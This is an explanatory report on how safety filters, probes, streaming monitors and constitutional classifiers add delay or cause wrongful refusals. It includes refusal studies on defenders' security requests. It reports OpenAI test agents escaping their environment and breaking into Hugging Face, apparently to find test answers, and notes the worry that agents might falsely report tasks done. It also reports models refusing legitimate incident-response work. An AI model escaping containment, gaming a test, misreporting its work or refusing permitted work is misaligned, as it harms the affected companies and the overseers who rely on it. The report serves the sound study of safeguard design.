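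Llorente-Saguer built a probe from 100 harmful and 100 harmless example prompts. It adds about 4 ms when the model is already processing the prompt. If the model has to run just for the probe, the check takes 26 ms. Llorente-Saguer also reports 50 ms for WildGuard, 74 ms for Llama Guard 3 and 90 ms for ShieldGemma, three separate guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the guard models ran on the RTX 3090, while the probe ran on a laptop processor and read much smaller models, mostly of around 1 billion parameters. But the main reason for the saving, that the guarded model has to read the prompt anyway, would hold on any hardware.

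The classifiers that took longer were not always more accurate. With each classifier set to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, WildGuard caught 99.6 per cent of harmful ones, Llama Guard 3 93 per cent, the probe 80 per cent and ShieldGemma 30 per cent. The prompts were single, undisguised messages in English, so all four classifiers may do worse against a determined attacker. A probe needs access to the model's internals, which customers who use a model through another company's service normally don't have.

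Probes can check the answer as well as the prompt, and Anthropic's constitutional classifiers include this kind of monitoring. Wei and colleagues built ADTGuard, a monitor that rescores the answer's risk at every token. It selects four of the model's layers, combines their activations with a running record of the earlier tokens, and estimates whether the answer has become harmful.

Wei and colleagues timed the monitor with a model of 8 billion parameters on an otherwise idle A800, another data-centre processor. The monitor added 2.33 ms per token. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 1,024, the total time rose by 12.4 per cent, from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds. The added time per token hardly changed as the prompt grew from 128 to 2,048 tokens.

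A separate guard model could do the same job by checking the answer every ten tokens. A 1,024-token answer would need about 100 checks, which would take more than 7 seconds of computing at Llama Guard 3's 74 ms per check. Prefix caching would reduce that, because each check otherwise reprocesses all the text from the previous one.

### How long the guarded model takes

A filter's delay matters less when the model is slow. In the test by Wei and colleagues, the unguarded model needed about 19 ms per token, so even a short paragraph of 100 tokens took nearly 2 seconds. Two checks at Uber's median speed would add 2 or 3 per cent to that.

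Response times are harder to establish for commercial models that companies use over the internet. Norgren works for LayerScale, whose software answers a standard question in about 43 ms by processing data before the question arrives. He reports that the software is 22 to 92 times faster than the hosted versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5. If these ratios apply to the 43 ms, the hosted models took about 1 to 4 seconds.

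This is a rough guide at best. The comparison comes from a company that sells a product built for the type of task tested, which was answering short questions about a long and constantly changing body of data. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

Reasoning models take longer because they write out their working before they answer. The formula for response time still applies if the working is counted as output. At 19 ms per token, 1,000 tokens of working would delay the first word of the answer by 19 seconds. GuardReasoner shows the same effect on a smaller scale. A 25 ms filter adds a negligible amount to a 19-second delay.

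Filters cause the largest proportional increase in response time in systems that are already very fast. If a system answers in 43 ms, two filters that take 25 ms each more than double its response time, to 93 ms. That would matter to an automatic control loop but not to a person reading a screen.

### A worked example

Suppose the doctor's question, with the attached notes, comes to 1,000 tokens and the answer to 300. Assume that the model produces its first token after 0.2 seconds and each later one after another 19 ms, and that nothing waits for the network or in a queue. Adding the measured times for different safeguards gives these totals:

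| Safeguards | First words appear after | Answer complete after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 s | 5.88 s |
| One-token input filter | 0.23 s | 5.91 s |
| One-token input filter and streaming monitor | 0.25 s | 6.62 s |
| One-token filters on the prompt and the complete answer | 5.93 s | 5.93 s |
| CoLaGuard on the prompt and the complete answer | 6.57 s | 6.57 s |
| GuardReasoner on the prompt and the complete answer | 14.70 s | 14.70 s |

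The table uses Uber's median of 25 ms for each one-token filter, ADTGuard for the streaming monitor, and the H100 times for the last two rows. These times come from different machines, so they show the rough size of each delay and don't predict the speed of any real system.

The two one-token filters add 50 ms to the time taken to deliver the complete answer, an increase of less than 1 per cent. Even if both calls were as slow as Uber's p99 under heavy load, they would add only about 0.2 seconds. But the doctor now waits almost 6 seconds to see anything, instead of 0.2 seconds for the first words. Nearly all of that wait is the time the model takes to write the answer, which the output filter holds back until it is complete.

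The streaming monitor lets the doctor start reading almost at once, but the full answer arrives 0.7 seconds later than with the pair of one-token filters.

Only GuardReasoner more than doubles the total time. Its two checks add 8.8 seconds, more than half of the 15 seconds of slack in the earlier missile example.

If both one-token filters ran in a remote data centre and each call spent 80 ms on the network, the network delay would add 160 ms, more than three times as long as the checks take.

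### Holding text back or stopping late

Holding back the whole answer lets the output filter judge the complete text, and the user never sees anything the filter would have blocked. However, the user waits longer for the first words. The alternatives release text earlier, but the filter has less evidence or the user has less protection.

ADTGuard checks each token before the user sees it, which delays the text only slightly. However, the beginning of a harmful answer can look harmless, so by the time the risk score rises, the user may already have read several sentences that the monitor would have blocked if it had processed the whole answer first.

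If a guard model checks output in small batches of tokens, the operator must also choose whether to hold each batch until it passes or release text immediately and stop when a batch fails. Suppose the guard takes 60 ms to check every ten tokens and the main model writes one token every 19 ms. Holding each batch delays its first token by about 0.23 seconds. Releasing text immediately adds no delay, but the reader sees all ten tokens of a bad batch and about three more that the model wrote during the check.

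Thirteen tokens of a long set of instructions for making a weapon are probably useless on their own, but that is more than enough to reveal a password or give the wrong dose of a drug. Stopping an output late may not help at all when the output is a command to another program.

Cutting off an answer partway through can also do harm. A nurse might see a dose but not the warning that would have followed it. For medical instructions, it may be safer to hold back each complete instruction, with its conditions, than to cut the text off at the point where the classifier raises an alarm.

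Early verdicts are often less accurate too. Wei and colleagues tested the guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen on one set of answers. Its F1 score was 85.9 when it judged complete answers. When it checked every ten tokens and a single alarm was enough to flag the whole answer, each additional check was another chance for a false alarm, and the score was 79.0.

Training can reduce wrongful flags without slowing the monitor. When Wei and colleagues trained ADTGuard to treat every token of a harmful answer as harmful, it wrongly flagged 137 harmless answers in one test and missed 10 harmful ones. They then trained it to raise its score only around the point where the harm appeared, which cut wrongful flags to 38 but raised the number of missed harmful answers to 31.

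## Checks against a written constitution

Developers use a constitution, or written set of principles, in three ways, and the word "constitutional" can refer to any of them:

- Constitutional training uses the document to shape the model before release.
- A constitutional classifier learns from examples that the developer generated from the document. It checks prompts and answers but never reads the document itself.
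- In a run-time review, a model reads the document during the request, then judges or rewrites the answer.

Training a model to follow a written constitution adds no check to wait for when the model is used, but a review against the constitution at run time often takes seconds. Anthropic has published how much computation its constitutional classifiers need but not how long they take, so their delay is harder to estimate.

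### Rules trained into the model

In Anthropic's original method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own draft answers, one principle at a time. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflect* that this happens only during training, to produce data. The finished model writes at the same speed as before, although its answers may become longer or shorter.

Reasoning models are a partial exception. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company's main reasoning models learn its safety policies in training and then reason about what is safe. Any tokens they generate while reasoning about a policy delay the start of the answer.

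Training can also replace much of a slower check. Bell and colleagues used a run-time review to improve 1,664 answers, then trained the model GPT-4.1 mini on the results. Its average score for following a set of 12 principles rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5, with no rules in the prompt. Answers given the full run-time review averaged 4.65. A second training method, which used pairs of better and worse answers, raised the score only to 1.70. The researchers suspect their trained models partly learned to imitate the form of a compliant answer, for example by naming the principles.

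### Rules read at run time

To change a trained-in rule, a developer has to retrain the model. With a run-time review, new rules apply from the next request, which could matter in an emergency that nobody had planned for.

Bell and colleagues tested a review in which the model drafts an answer with the rules in its prompt, then rates the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is below 3, the model writes a critique and a new answer. Otherwise it keeps the draft.

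With the 12 principles, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult, the review used 5.0 times as many tokens as putting the rules in the prompt and cut the rate of violations from 7.7 to 3.5 per cent. With simpler principles that the model already followed, it used 3.7 times as many tokens but cut the rate only from 0.27 to 0.20 per cent. A run-time review therefore helps least when training has already taught the model to follow the rules.

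Those totals combine the tokens a model reads with the tokens it writes, which take longer. Later in the year, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, counted the two separately for five models. They also trained the models to do the whole review in one pass. The times below leave out reading time and assume 19 ms per written token, as in the test by Wei and colleagues.

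| Method | Tokens written | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 238 | 4.5 s |
| Prompted review and rewrite | 805 | 15.3 s |
| Trained review and rewrite | 1,424 | 27.1 s |

The trained version writes about 856 tokens of draft and critique before the final answer, so the user would wait about 16 seconds for that answer to start. The final answer is also more than twice as long as the one from the prompt-only method, so it takes longer to read.

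The extra time improves the answers. On medical questions, an AI judge preferred the trained version to the prompt-only one in 63 to 91 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. A doctor with ten minutes might accept the delay, but it would exceed the 15 seconds of slack in the earlier missile example.

A reviewer that only judges can finish sooner because it writes less. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) tested checks on commands to physical devices, where one rule might require a recent reading from a presence sensor. Models that read the full policy in prose took 0.42 to 5.37 seconds per case. When the same rules ran as ordinary program code, a decision took about 1 ms. In *Jev-Guard* (2026), reviewing an agent's action against an editable policy took about 240 ms.

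OpenAI has an internal model, Safety Reasoner, that uses reasoning to check whether a text complies with a given policy. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 per cent of the total computation for the product. OpenAI calls the approach "time and compute-intensive", so it uses small classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes releases the answer before the review is finished.

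Slow reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), Safety Reasoner classified 52 per cent of test items correctly under every policy that applied to them, and GPT-5 scored 43 per cent. The test was strict, since one mistake on any policy counted as a failure. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than a model that reasons from the policy.

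Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for its programming agent, Claude Code. In "auto mode", a model checks each proposed action against written criteria before the action runs. The model first gives a one-token verdict and reasons step by step only if that verdict is to block. *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that these checks "may have a small impact" on the delay for each tool call but gives no figure.

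### Anthropic's first classifiers

A constitutional classifier learns its rules from examples during training, so it doesn't need to read them at run time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the first version. Its constitution listed harmless topics, such as high-school chemistry, and harmful ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generated sample prompts and answers for each topic, and the researchers used them to train two classifiers. One checked the user's input, and the other rescored the answer at every token so it could stop a harmful answer partway through.

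An early prototype refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The improved version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 per cent more compute. It blocked 95 per cent of test attacks, while the model alone blocked 14 per cent.

The overhead and refusal figures are both less exact than they look. Sharma and colleagues calculated the overhead by applying estimated costs per token to a sample of real queries, and assumed efficient software. The rise in refusals was measured over 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, says the increase was not statistically significant.

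### A probe on every exchange

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. This classifier is harder to fool but needed 50 per cent more computation. They offset the increase with a cascade, in which a fast check examines everything and a more computationally demanding one examines only what the first flags. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe.

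The probe takes the activations that the guarded model computes for each token, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

raw score = (weight 1 × activation 1) + (weight 2 × activation 2) + … + a constant

A high score from the probe suggests harmful content. Training sets the probe's weights, and the score is all it has to compute. For Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

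Scores for single tokens are noisy, so one odd word could trigger a false alarm. To smooth the scores, the researchers average the raw scores of the latest 16 tokens during training. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it stores only one number between tokens.

Suppose harmless tokens score −4, harmful ones score +4, and the alarm sounds when the 16-token average rises above zero. One stray +4 among 15 harmless tokens gives an average of −3.5, so the alarm doesn't sound. If the text turns harmful and stays that way, the average passes zero at the ninth harmful token. At 19 ms per token, that takes about 0.17 seconds. Smoothing delays the alarm without slowing the answer, and the user may see those nine tokens unless the system holds text back.

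In tests, the probe caught the most attacks when it averaged over around 16 tokens, and it did worse with much shorter or longer averages.

When the smoothed score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score weights the probe at 55 per cent and the larger classifier at 45 per cent. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination is more accurate than either alone.

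Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores real requests without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic for refusal.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05 per cent as refusals of harmless queries and calls it an 87 per cent drop from the first system's 0.38 per cent. The research paper defines the figure as a share of all queries, so it may include some justified refusals. The paper also reports a rate of 0.073 per cent for its rebuilt version of the older system, which would make the drop about a third.

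Using less computation does not seem to have weakened the protection. People paid to break the systems found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt older system and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. The new system's rate is uncertain because it rests on a single finding, but there is no sign that the new system is easier to break. Google has also added probes to its production models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

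### The arithmetic of a cascade

The average cost of a two-stage cascade is:

cost per exchange = first-stage cost + (share escalated × second-stage cost)

Before they adopted the probe, Cunningham and colleagues used a small language model as the first stage. It needed about a third as much computation as the second stage and escalated about 10 per cent of traffic. Together, the two stages therefore needed about 43 per cent (33 + 10) of the computation that the second stage would have needed to check everything.

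The first stage accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433 units, or 77 per cent, because it runs on every exchange. Halving that 0.333 would reduce the total by 38 per cent, while halving the share of exchanges escalated would reduce it by only about 12 per cent.

A linear probe reduces first-stage computation further, almost to zero. With 5.5 per cent escalated, the average falls to 0.055 units, about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the reduction the researchers report.

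The formula fits less well elsewhere. The small-model cascade should cut computation by a factor of 2.3, and the researchers credit a newer second-stage classifier with a further factor of 3. Together these give a factor of 6.9, but the reported reduction was 5.4, possibly because escalated exchanges are longer than average, which the formula ignores.

According to the paper, the final system uses 3.5 per cent as much computation as the rebuilt older system. That percentage is relative to the older system, not to the guarded model. If the older system's overhead on the guarded model was 23.7 per cent, the new overhead is 0.035 × 23.7, or about 0.8 per cent. Anthropic reports roughly 1 per cent.

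The agreement is only a consistency check, because the figures describe different systems. The 23.7 per cent is for the original classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 3.5 per cent is relative to the rebuilt version, which had a smaller output classifier and guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's 1 per cent is an estimate for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, although the month of deployment was on Sonnet 4.5. The same classifier also adds a smaller percentage of compute when the model it guards uses more.

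### From compute to seconds

None of these percentages is a waiting time. Both generations of Anthropic's research report computation, and neither gives the added delay in seconds.

Suppose a model takes 10 seconds to write each answer, and a cascade with a negligible first stage adds 1 per cent to the computation. Over 1,000 answers, the model works for 10,000 seconds and the second stage for 100, if both run on similar hardware. With 5.5 per cent escalated, those 100 seconds fall on 55 exchanges, at about 1.8 seconds each. The users' wait depends on how the engineers arrange the check:

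| Arrangement | Added wait for 945 ordinary exchanges | Added wait for 55 escalated exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Second stage runs beside the model and no text waits for it | None | None |
| Text stops until the second stage finishes | None | 1.8 s |
| Text stops, and the second stage has a 2-second queue | None | 3.8 s |

The compute overhead is 1 per cent in every row. In the second row, the added wait averages only 0.1 seconds, but one user in 18 notices a pause. Cunningham and colleagues do not say whether Claude's text pauses during an escalation.

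*BACGUARD* (2026) reports the same pattern in a test of a guard that stops website users from reaching data they have no right to see. The test sent 300 simultaneous requests, of which 10 per cent went to a language model. The median time was 27.7 ms, but the requests that went to the model took about 2 seconds, and the overall 95th and 99th percentiles were also about 2 seconds. The language model also became a bottleneck, cutting the system's capacity from 232 to 42 requests per second.

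If each exchange independently has a 5.5 per cent chance of escalating, an agent's 20-exchange task has a 68 per cent chance of at least one escalation.

The probe may also take longer than its tiny amount of arithmetic suggests, because the server has to collect the activations first. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, gives a formula for a probe that must finish before the model can continue:

added time per token = number of layers read × (time to copy out one layer's activations + time to run the probe on them)

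If copying took 0.05 ms per layer, reading 46 layers one at a time would add 2.3 ms per token, or 12 per cent of a 19 ms step, even if the probe itself took no time. Reading the layers together could be much faster.

Published timings for small detectors on 8-billion-parameter models vary widely. Wei and colleagues' monitor, which is more complex than a linear probe, is at the high end at 2.33 ms per token. The detector in *ROM* (2026), which looks for needless reasoning rather than harm, took 0.11 to 0.16 ms per token, or 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of the time for each step. Over a 300-token answer, that would add less than 0.05 seconds. Anthropic's probe does less arithmetic than either, but its delay also depends on how the server handles the activations.

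Khatri's software can instead run a probe asynchronously, so that the model keeps generating text while the probe runs. This adds no delay, but the probe can no longer stop the next token. If the model does wait for the probe, other users may be delayed too, because servers commonly process many requests in one batch. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, a pause for one request's probe can hold up the whole batch.

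The missing measurement is a timed comparison of the same requests run through Anthropic's production system with the classifiers on and off, and separate results for escalated exchanges.

The requests should include questions that emergency staff ask. Anthropic's classifiers screen for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did, so a poisons specialist treating victims of a chemical leak could trigger the second stage much more often than the average user.

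## Wrongful refusals

If one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a poisons specialist's question, the second check might take a couple of seconds. If the classifier then blocks the question, the specialist has to find the answer elsewhere, which can take hours.

The best-known example so far comes from computer security, where defenders have to study the same commands and code that attackers use.

### The Hugging Face response

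Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. They entered on Saturday 11 July and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

The security team then had to work out, from more than 17,000 recorded events, which credentials the agents had touched and which of their actions had done real damage. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the logs to leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident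 responder from an attacker".

The company later named the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), so they may have done some of it.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. With its help, Hugging Face did "in hours what would usually take days". Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials it contained, inside the company.

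The same work takes days by hand. If an analyst needed 30 seconds for each event, 17,000 events would take 142 hours, or about three working days for a team of six.

The disclosure does not give a time for the switch to GLM-5.2 or make clear whether the agents still had access when the commercial models refused. If they did, the refusals gave them more time to do damage. If not, the refusals only delayed the repairs and any warnings to customers. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch because open-weight models are its business. A hospital or a small firm would probably have needed much longer.

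Slow alerting, which had nothing to do with the safeguards on Claude, may have caused a longer delay than the refusals. Several security tools issued alerts during the attack, but nothing raised the alerts' priority or connected them, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents were inside for about two and a half days, mostly over a weekend, so an alert could have waited up to that long. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week".

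Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to test a capable model on their own machines before an incident. Rob Lee, a former chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, helped write an industry review of the attack and gives the same advice. He wrote for SANS that "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is."

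### Refusals in a defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI refuses defenders' requests, using 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of students protect live systems against professional attackers. All the prompts came from defenders in an authorised competition, so the researchers counted every refusal as wrongful.

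The models refused 12.2 per cent of the prompts. The rate was 18.9 per cent for incident response, 34.3 per cent for malware analysis and 43.8 per cent for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker can use them).

There were no refusals for log analysis, although this was the task on which Hugging Face got stuck. The most likely explanation is what the logs contained. Hugging Face submitted large volumes of working attack code, while a student might ask how to search a log for failed logins. A hosted service may also have separate classifiers that block requests the model itself would have answered. The refusal rate for a type of task can therefore be far lower than the rate for the worst cases of that task.

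Campbell and colleagues used software to search the answers for typical phrases. Their figures include outright refusals, refusals with an explanation, and vague answers. A vague answer may still be of some use, but it can waste more time than a plain refusal because the user has to read it before finding out that the important part is missing.

The models refused 30.5 per cent of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2 per cent of other prompts. They also refused more often when users stated their authority, for example by writing that they were on the defending team (21.8 per cent, against 11.6 per cent without such a statement).

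Part of that gap may arise because people mention their authority mainly when asking for something sensitive. But a follow-up test on the same tasks suggested that the statement itself also had an effect. Campbell and colleagues suggest this may be because the statement signals that the request is risky, or because the models have learned that attackers make the same claim falsely. Some suspicion is reasonable because a model can't verify a stranger's claim, but it is harder to defend a system that is less likely to help people when they honestly state their authority.

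The models seem to refuse requests whose overall meaning is close to that of a harmful request, rather than simply reacting to forbidden words. This matters for defenders because much of their work is close in meaning to an attack. The researchers trained classifiers to predict which prompts would be refused, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only whether a prompt contained attack vocabulary or a statement of authority scored 0.572, while one that used embeddings of the prompts scored 0.827.

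Campbell and colleagues expect refusals to do more damage when an AI agent runs the defence without supervision. A person who is refused can go back to manual methods, but an agent might fail silently and report the task as complete, leaving the system exposed. The worry is plausible, but the study tested only single prompts and did not measure this.

### Results for newer models

In the competition study, the refusal rate was 19.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 6.6 per cent for Llama 3.3. Developers released all three models in 2024 and have since replaced them, so the exact rates are out of date, but wrongful refusals still occur.

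*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three runs out of five. The paper argues for specialised security models, and its results support this. The results also mean that a security team can't rely on a single rehearsal, because a model that helps in rehearsal may refuse similar work later.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed measurement, testing ten models on 430 tasks involving vulnerable software. Each task has three independent parts: looking for a security flaw and explaining it, demonstrating the flaw (for instance by making the program crash), and writing a working attack.

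Saebo and colleagues classed explaining a flaw as safe and writing an attack as unsafe. Demonstrating a flaw can be either, so three security experts rated each demonstration from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring an attacker to a usable attack. A demonstration rated 1 shows only that the flaw is real and reachable, while one rated 4 is a usable attack or nearly so. The researchers treated ratings of 1 and 2 as safe.

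Seven of the ten models were closed, meaning users can't download them. Five of these refused every unsafe request, but they also refused between 28 and 62 per cent of the safe ones. The other two closed models helped with some unsafe requests and were poor at telling low-risk demonstrations from high-risk ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything.

These rates are higher than those from the competition, but the two are not directly comparable. The newer test covers finding and demonstrating flaws rather than responding to a break-in, so it can't show whether refusals during incidents have become more or less common.

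Wrongful refusals also depend on where the line between safe and unsafe is drawn, which experts dispute. When two trained experts with written instructions rated the same demonstration, they put it on the same side of that line in 82.4 per cent of comparisons. In the rest, roughly one in six, they disagreed about whether a model should help. No filter can satisfy both experts in those cases, so some wrongful refusals would remain even with a much better classifier.

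### The average cost of a refusal

Anthropic's newest constitutional classifiers, which flag 0.05 per cent of general traffic for refusal, do not screen for cyberattacks.

Even if a security filter had the same rate, developers would learn little from it about emergencies, because emergency users send a very small share of all requests. Suppose incident responders send 1 request in 2,000. A filter could refuse all of their requests and nobody else's, and still have an overall rate of 0.05 per cent. To find out how a safeguard affects responders, a developer has to test it on requests from responders.

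The table shows each refusal rate multiplied by two assumed recovery times, one hour for a team that has to set up another model and one minute for a team with a tested model ready.

| Requests | Refusal rate | Average delay if recovery takes 1 minute | Average delay if recovery takes 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| General traffic | 0.05% | 0.03 s | 1.8 s |
| Competition, all prompts | 12.2% | 7 s | 7 min |
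| Competition, incident response | 18.9% | 11 s | 11 min |
| Competition, system hardening | 43.8% | 26 s | 26 min |

If recovering from a refusal takes an hour, refusals would add an average of about 11 minutes to each request in incident response. That is about 27,000 times as long as the 25 ms Uber's input filter typically takes to check a prompt.

At that refusal rate, nearly one request in five takes an extra hour to answer, and the rest are not delayed. If the team has 30 minutes before an intruder reaches something important, those answers will come too late.

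The average also counts an hour for every refusal, so it can overstate the delay when a team makes many requests. A team that moves to a more permissive model after the first refusal loses that hour only once. If refusals are independent, an investigation with ten requests has an 88 per cent chance of at least one refusal. The expected delay for the whole investigation is then about 53 minutes, rather than the 113 minutes expected if every refusal took an hour. At the general rate of 0.05 per cent, the expected delay would be 18 seconds.

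However, refusals are unlikely to be independent. Campbell and colleagues found that the models had refused 32.7 per cent of the ten prompts closest in meaning to each refused prompt, compared with 12.3 per cent of the ten closest to each prompt they had not refused. The requests in one investigation tend to resemble each other, so one team may get a series of refusals while another gets none.

The table also shows that the average delay depends heavily on preparation. Cutting the recovery time from an hour to a minute makes the average delay 60 times shorter, even if the filter refuses just as often. If recovery still took an hour, the refusal rate for incident response would have to fall from 18.9 to about 0.3 per cent to achieve the same reduction.

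### Verified access for defenders

Some refusals happen because the provider doesn't know who is asking. The provider can reduce these by checking defenders' identities in advance and relaxing the filters for those it approves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is an example of this form of pre-authorisation.

Any customer can use Anthropic's generally available models to review code for security problems, fix known flaws and sort through security alerts. The classifiers may interrupt other work, such as malware analysis or testing whether an attack succeeds. Approved customers get less restrictive classifiers at one of three levels:

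- Defense Access is open to organisations and to individuals with a paid plan.
- Red Team Access is for organisations only. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.
- Specialized Access is also for organisations only, and Anthropic reviews each one in depth together with the US government.

Applicants describe their security work and prove their identity. For an organisation, Anthropic asks for a legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying may have to take a live selfie. Organisations seeking Defense Access must also protect their accounts with multi-factor authentication and, at least every seven days, replace the keys their software uses to reach the model. Stricter rules will ban long-lived keys from 15 December 2026.

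As of October 2026, Anthropic aims to send a decision, or a request for more information, within seven business days. In July, when the programme had a single level of access, the target was two. Customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud service wait about five more business days for Mythos, one of the models in the programme, so they could wait about 12 business days even if Anthropic asks for nothing else.

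These are targets, and actual times may differ. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* reports that its author, a security practitioner, was blocked while using Claude Code and received approval "a few days" after registering.

None of these times is short enough for an attack that has already begun. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July and lost access on Monday 13 July. If Hugging Face had applied as soon as they entered, a two-business-day target would have expired on 14 July and a seven-business-day target on 21 July. Organisations that apply before they need the access avoid this wait during an attack.

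Approved customers can still be blocked. Anthropic's usage policy applies to them in full, their work has to fall within their level of access, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw that access later. In an e-mail to one customer, Anthropic (2026) explained that its systems will continue to block prohibited work, such as ransomware development, whatever the customer's status. Anthropic also acknowledged that the filters may wrongly block approved work, and offered a form for reporting such cases, which staff then review. These reviews may help to improve the filters, but a team responding to an attack would still need another model.

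The programme also leaves a gap in emergencies, because a customer's approval covers only work on its own code, products and infrastructure. A security company that wants to use its access on a client's systems must apply separately for that service. Many small organisations have no security team and would call in an outside company after a break-in, so their protection depends on whether that company applied in time.

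### The case for keeping limits

Anthropic says it wants to give defenders advanced capabilities as widely as it responsibly can. It is cautious because it may be unable to confirm who an applicant is, someone could pass the capabilities on or put them to another use, and an outside party could compel an approved organisation to share its access. It considers these risks higher for organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, so it is more cautious with them.

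By default, the programme also requires Anthropic to retain customers' data so that it can look for misuse. This is a drawback for defenders. Hugging Face valued keeping all attacker data on its own machines, which is impossible with a hosted model. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

Saebo and colleagues showed that the risk of helping attackers is real. They asked two open-weight models to write working attacks, with and without a demonstration of the flaw. On the 27 tasks with demonstrations rated 4, the demonstration raised one model's successes from 15 to 26 and the other's from 21 to 26. On the 24 tasks rated 3, successes rose from 14 to 17 and from 11 to 18. A defender might ask for such a demonstration to confirm that a flaw is serious, but the same answer would save an attacker much of the work.

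The Hugging Face attack is also a reason for caution about loosening safeguards. For the test, OpenAI had reduced its models' tendency to refuse security tasks and switched off the usual classifiers, and those models carried out the break-in. The normal safeguards might not have prevented it. The incident involved both harm from a safeguard that was too strict and harm that followed when safeguards were off.

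Limits on hosted models protect less if attackers can do the same work with a downloaded model. Criminals could download GLM-5.2 just as Hugging Face could. In the tests by Saebo and colleagues, the three open-weight models completed 59 to 64 per cent of the unsafe tasks whose results the researchers could check, the highest rates of any models tested. This was partly because they seldom refused, so the comparison does not measure what the closed models could do without their limits.

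A closed model's refusal may deny an attacker a real advantage if no open-weight model can do the task, which makes some delay for defenders easier to justify. If an open-weight model can do the task just as well, the refusal hardly slows an attacker, but a defender who has no other model ready may still lose an hour.

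## Human confirmation

A person takes much longer to approve an action than a classifier takes to check it. In recent experiments, people spent about 8 to 39 seconds on each action an AI agent proposed, while Uber's filter typically needs 25 ms. Pressing the button takes only about a tenth of a second. People spend the rest of the time noticing the request, working out what it means and deciding whether to approve it, and a confirmation that leaves no time for these steps protects very little.

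### The parts of a confirmation

A confirmation has five parts, which happen one after another:

1. The request reaches the person, who may be at the console or in another building.
2. The person notices it.
3. They rebuild the picture of what is happening and what the system proposes to do.
4. They decide.
5. They enter the answer.

Reaction-time tests measure the fastest possible form of human confirmation. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults to press a button as soon as a signal appeared. They took 231 ms on average. The researchers estimated that detecting the signal took 131 ms, which leaves about 100 ms for the press.

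People react more slowly when they have to choose between responses. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) reports reaction times for 2,196 people, tested with one button and then with four. With one button, the average reaction time was 290 ms at age 30 and 354 ms at age 69. When people had to pick the right button out of four, it was 539 ms at age 30 and 729 ms at age 69.

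An approver chooses between yes and no. In a two-choice test in *Age-related changes in motor planning for prior intentions*, young adults averaged 365 ms and older adults 414 ms. Participants had to answer within half a second, so these averages probably leave out some slower responses. Even an approver watching the screen with a finger on the button is therefore unlikely to answer in much less than 0.4 seconds.

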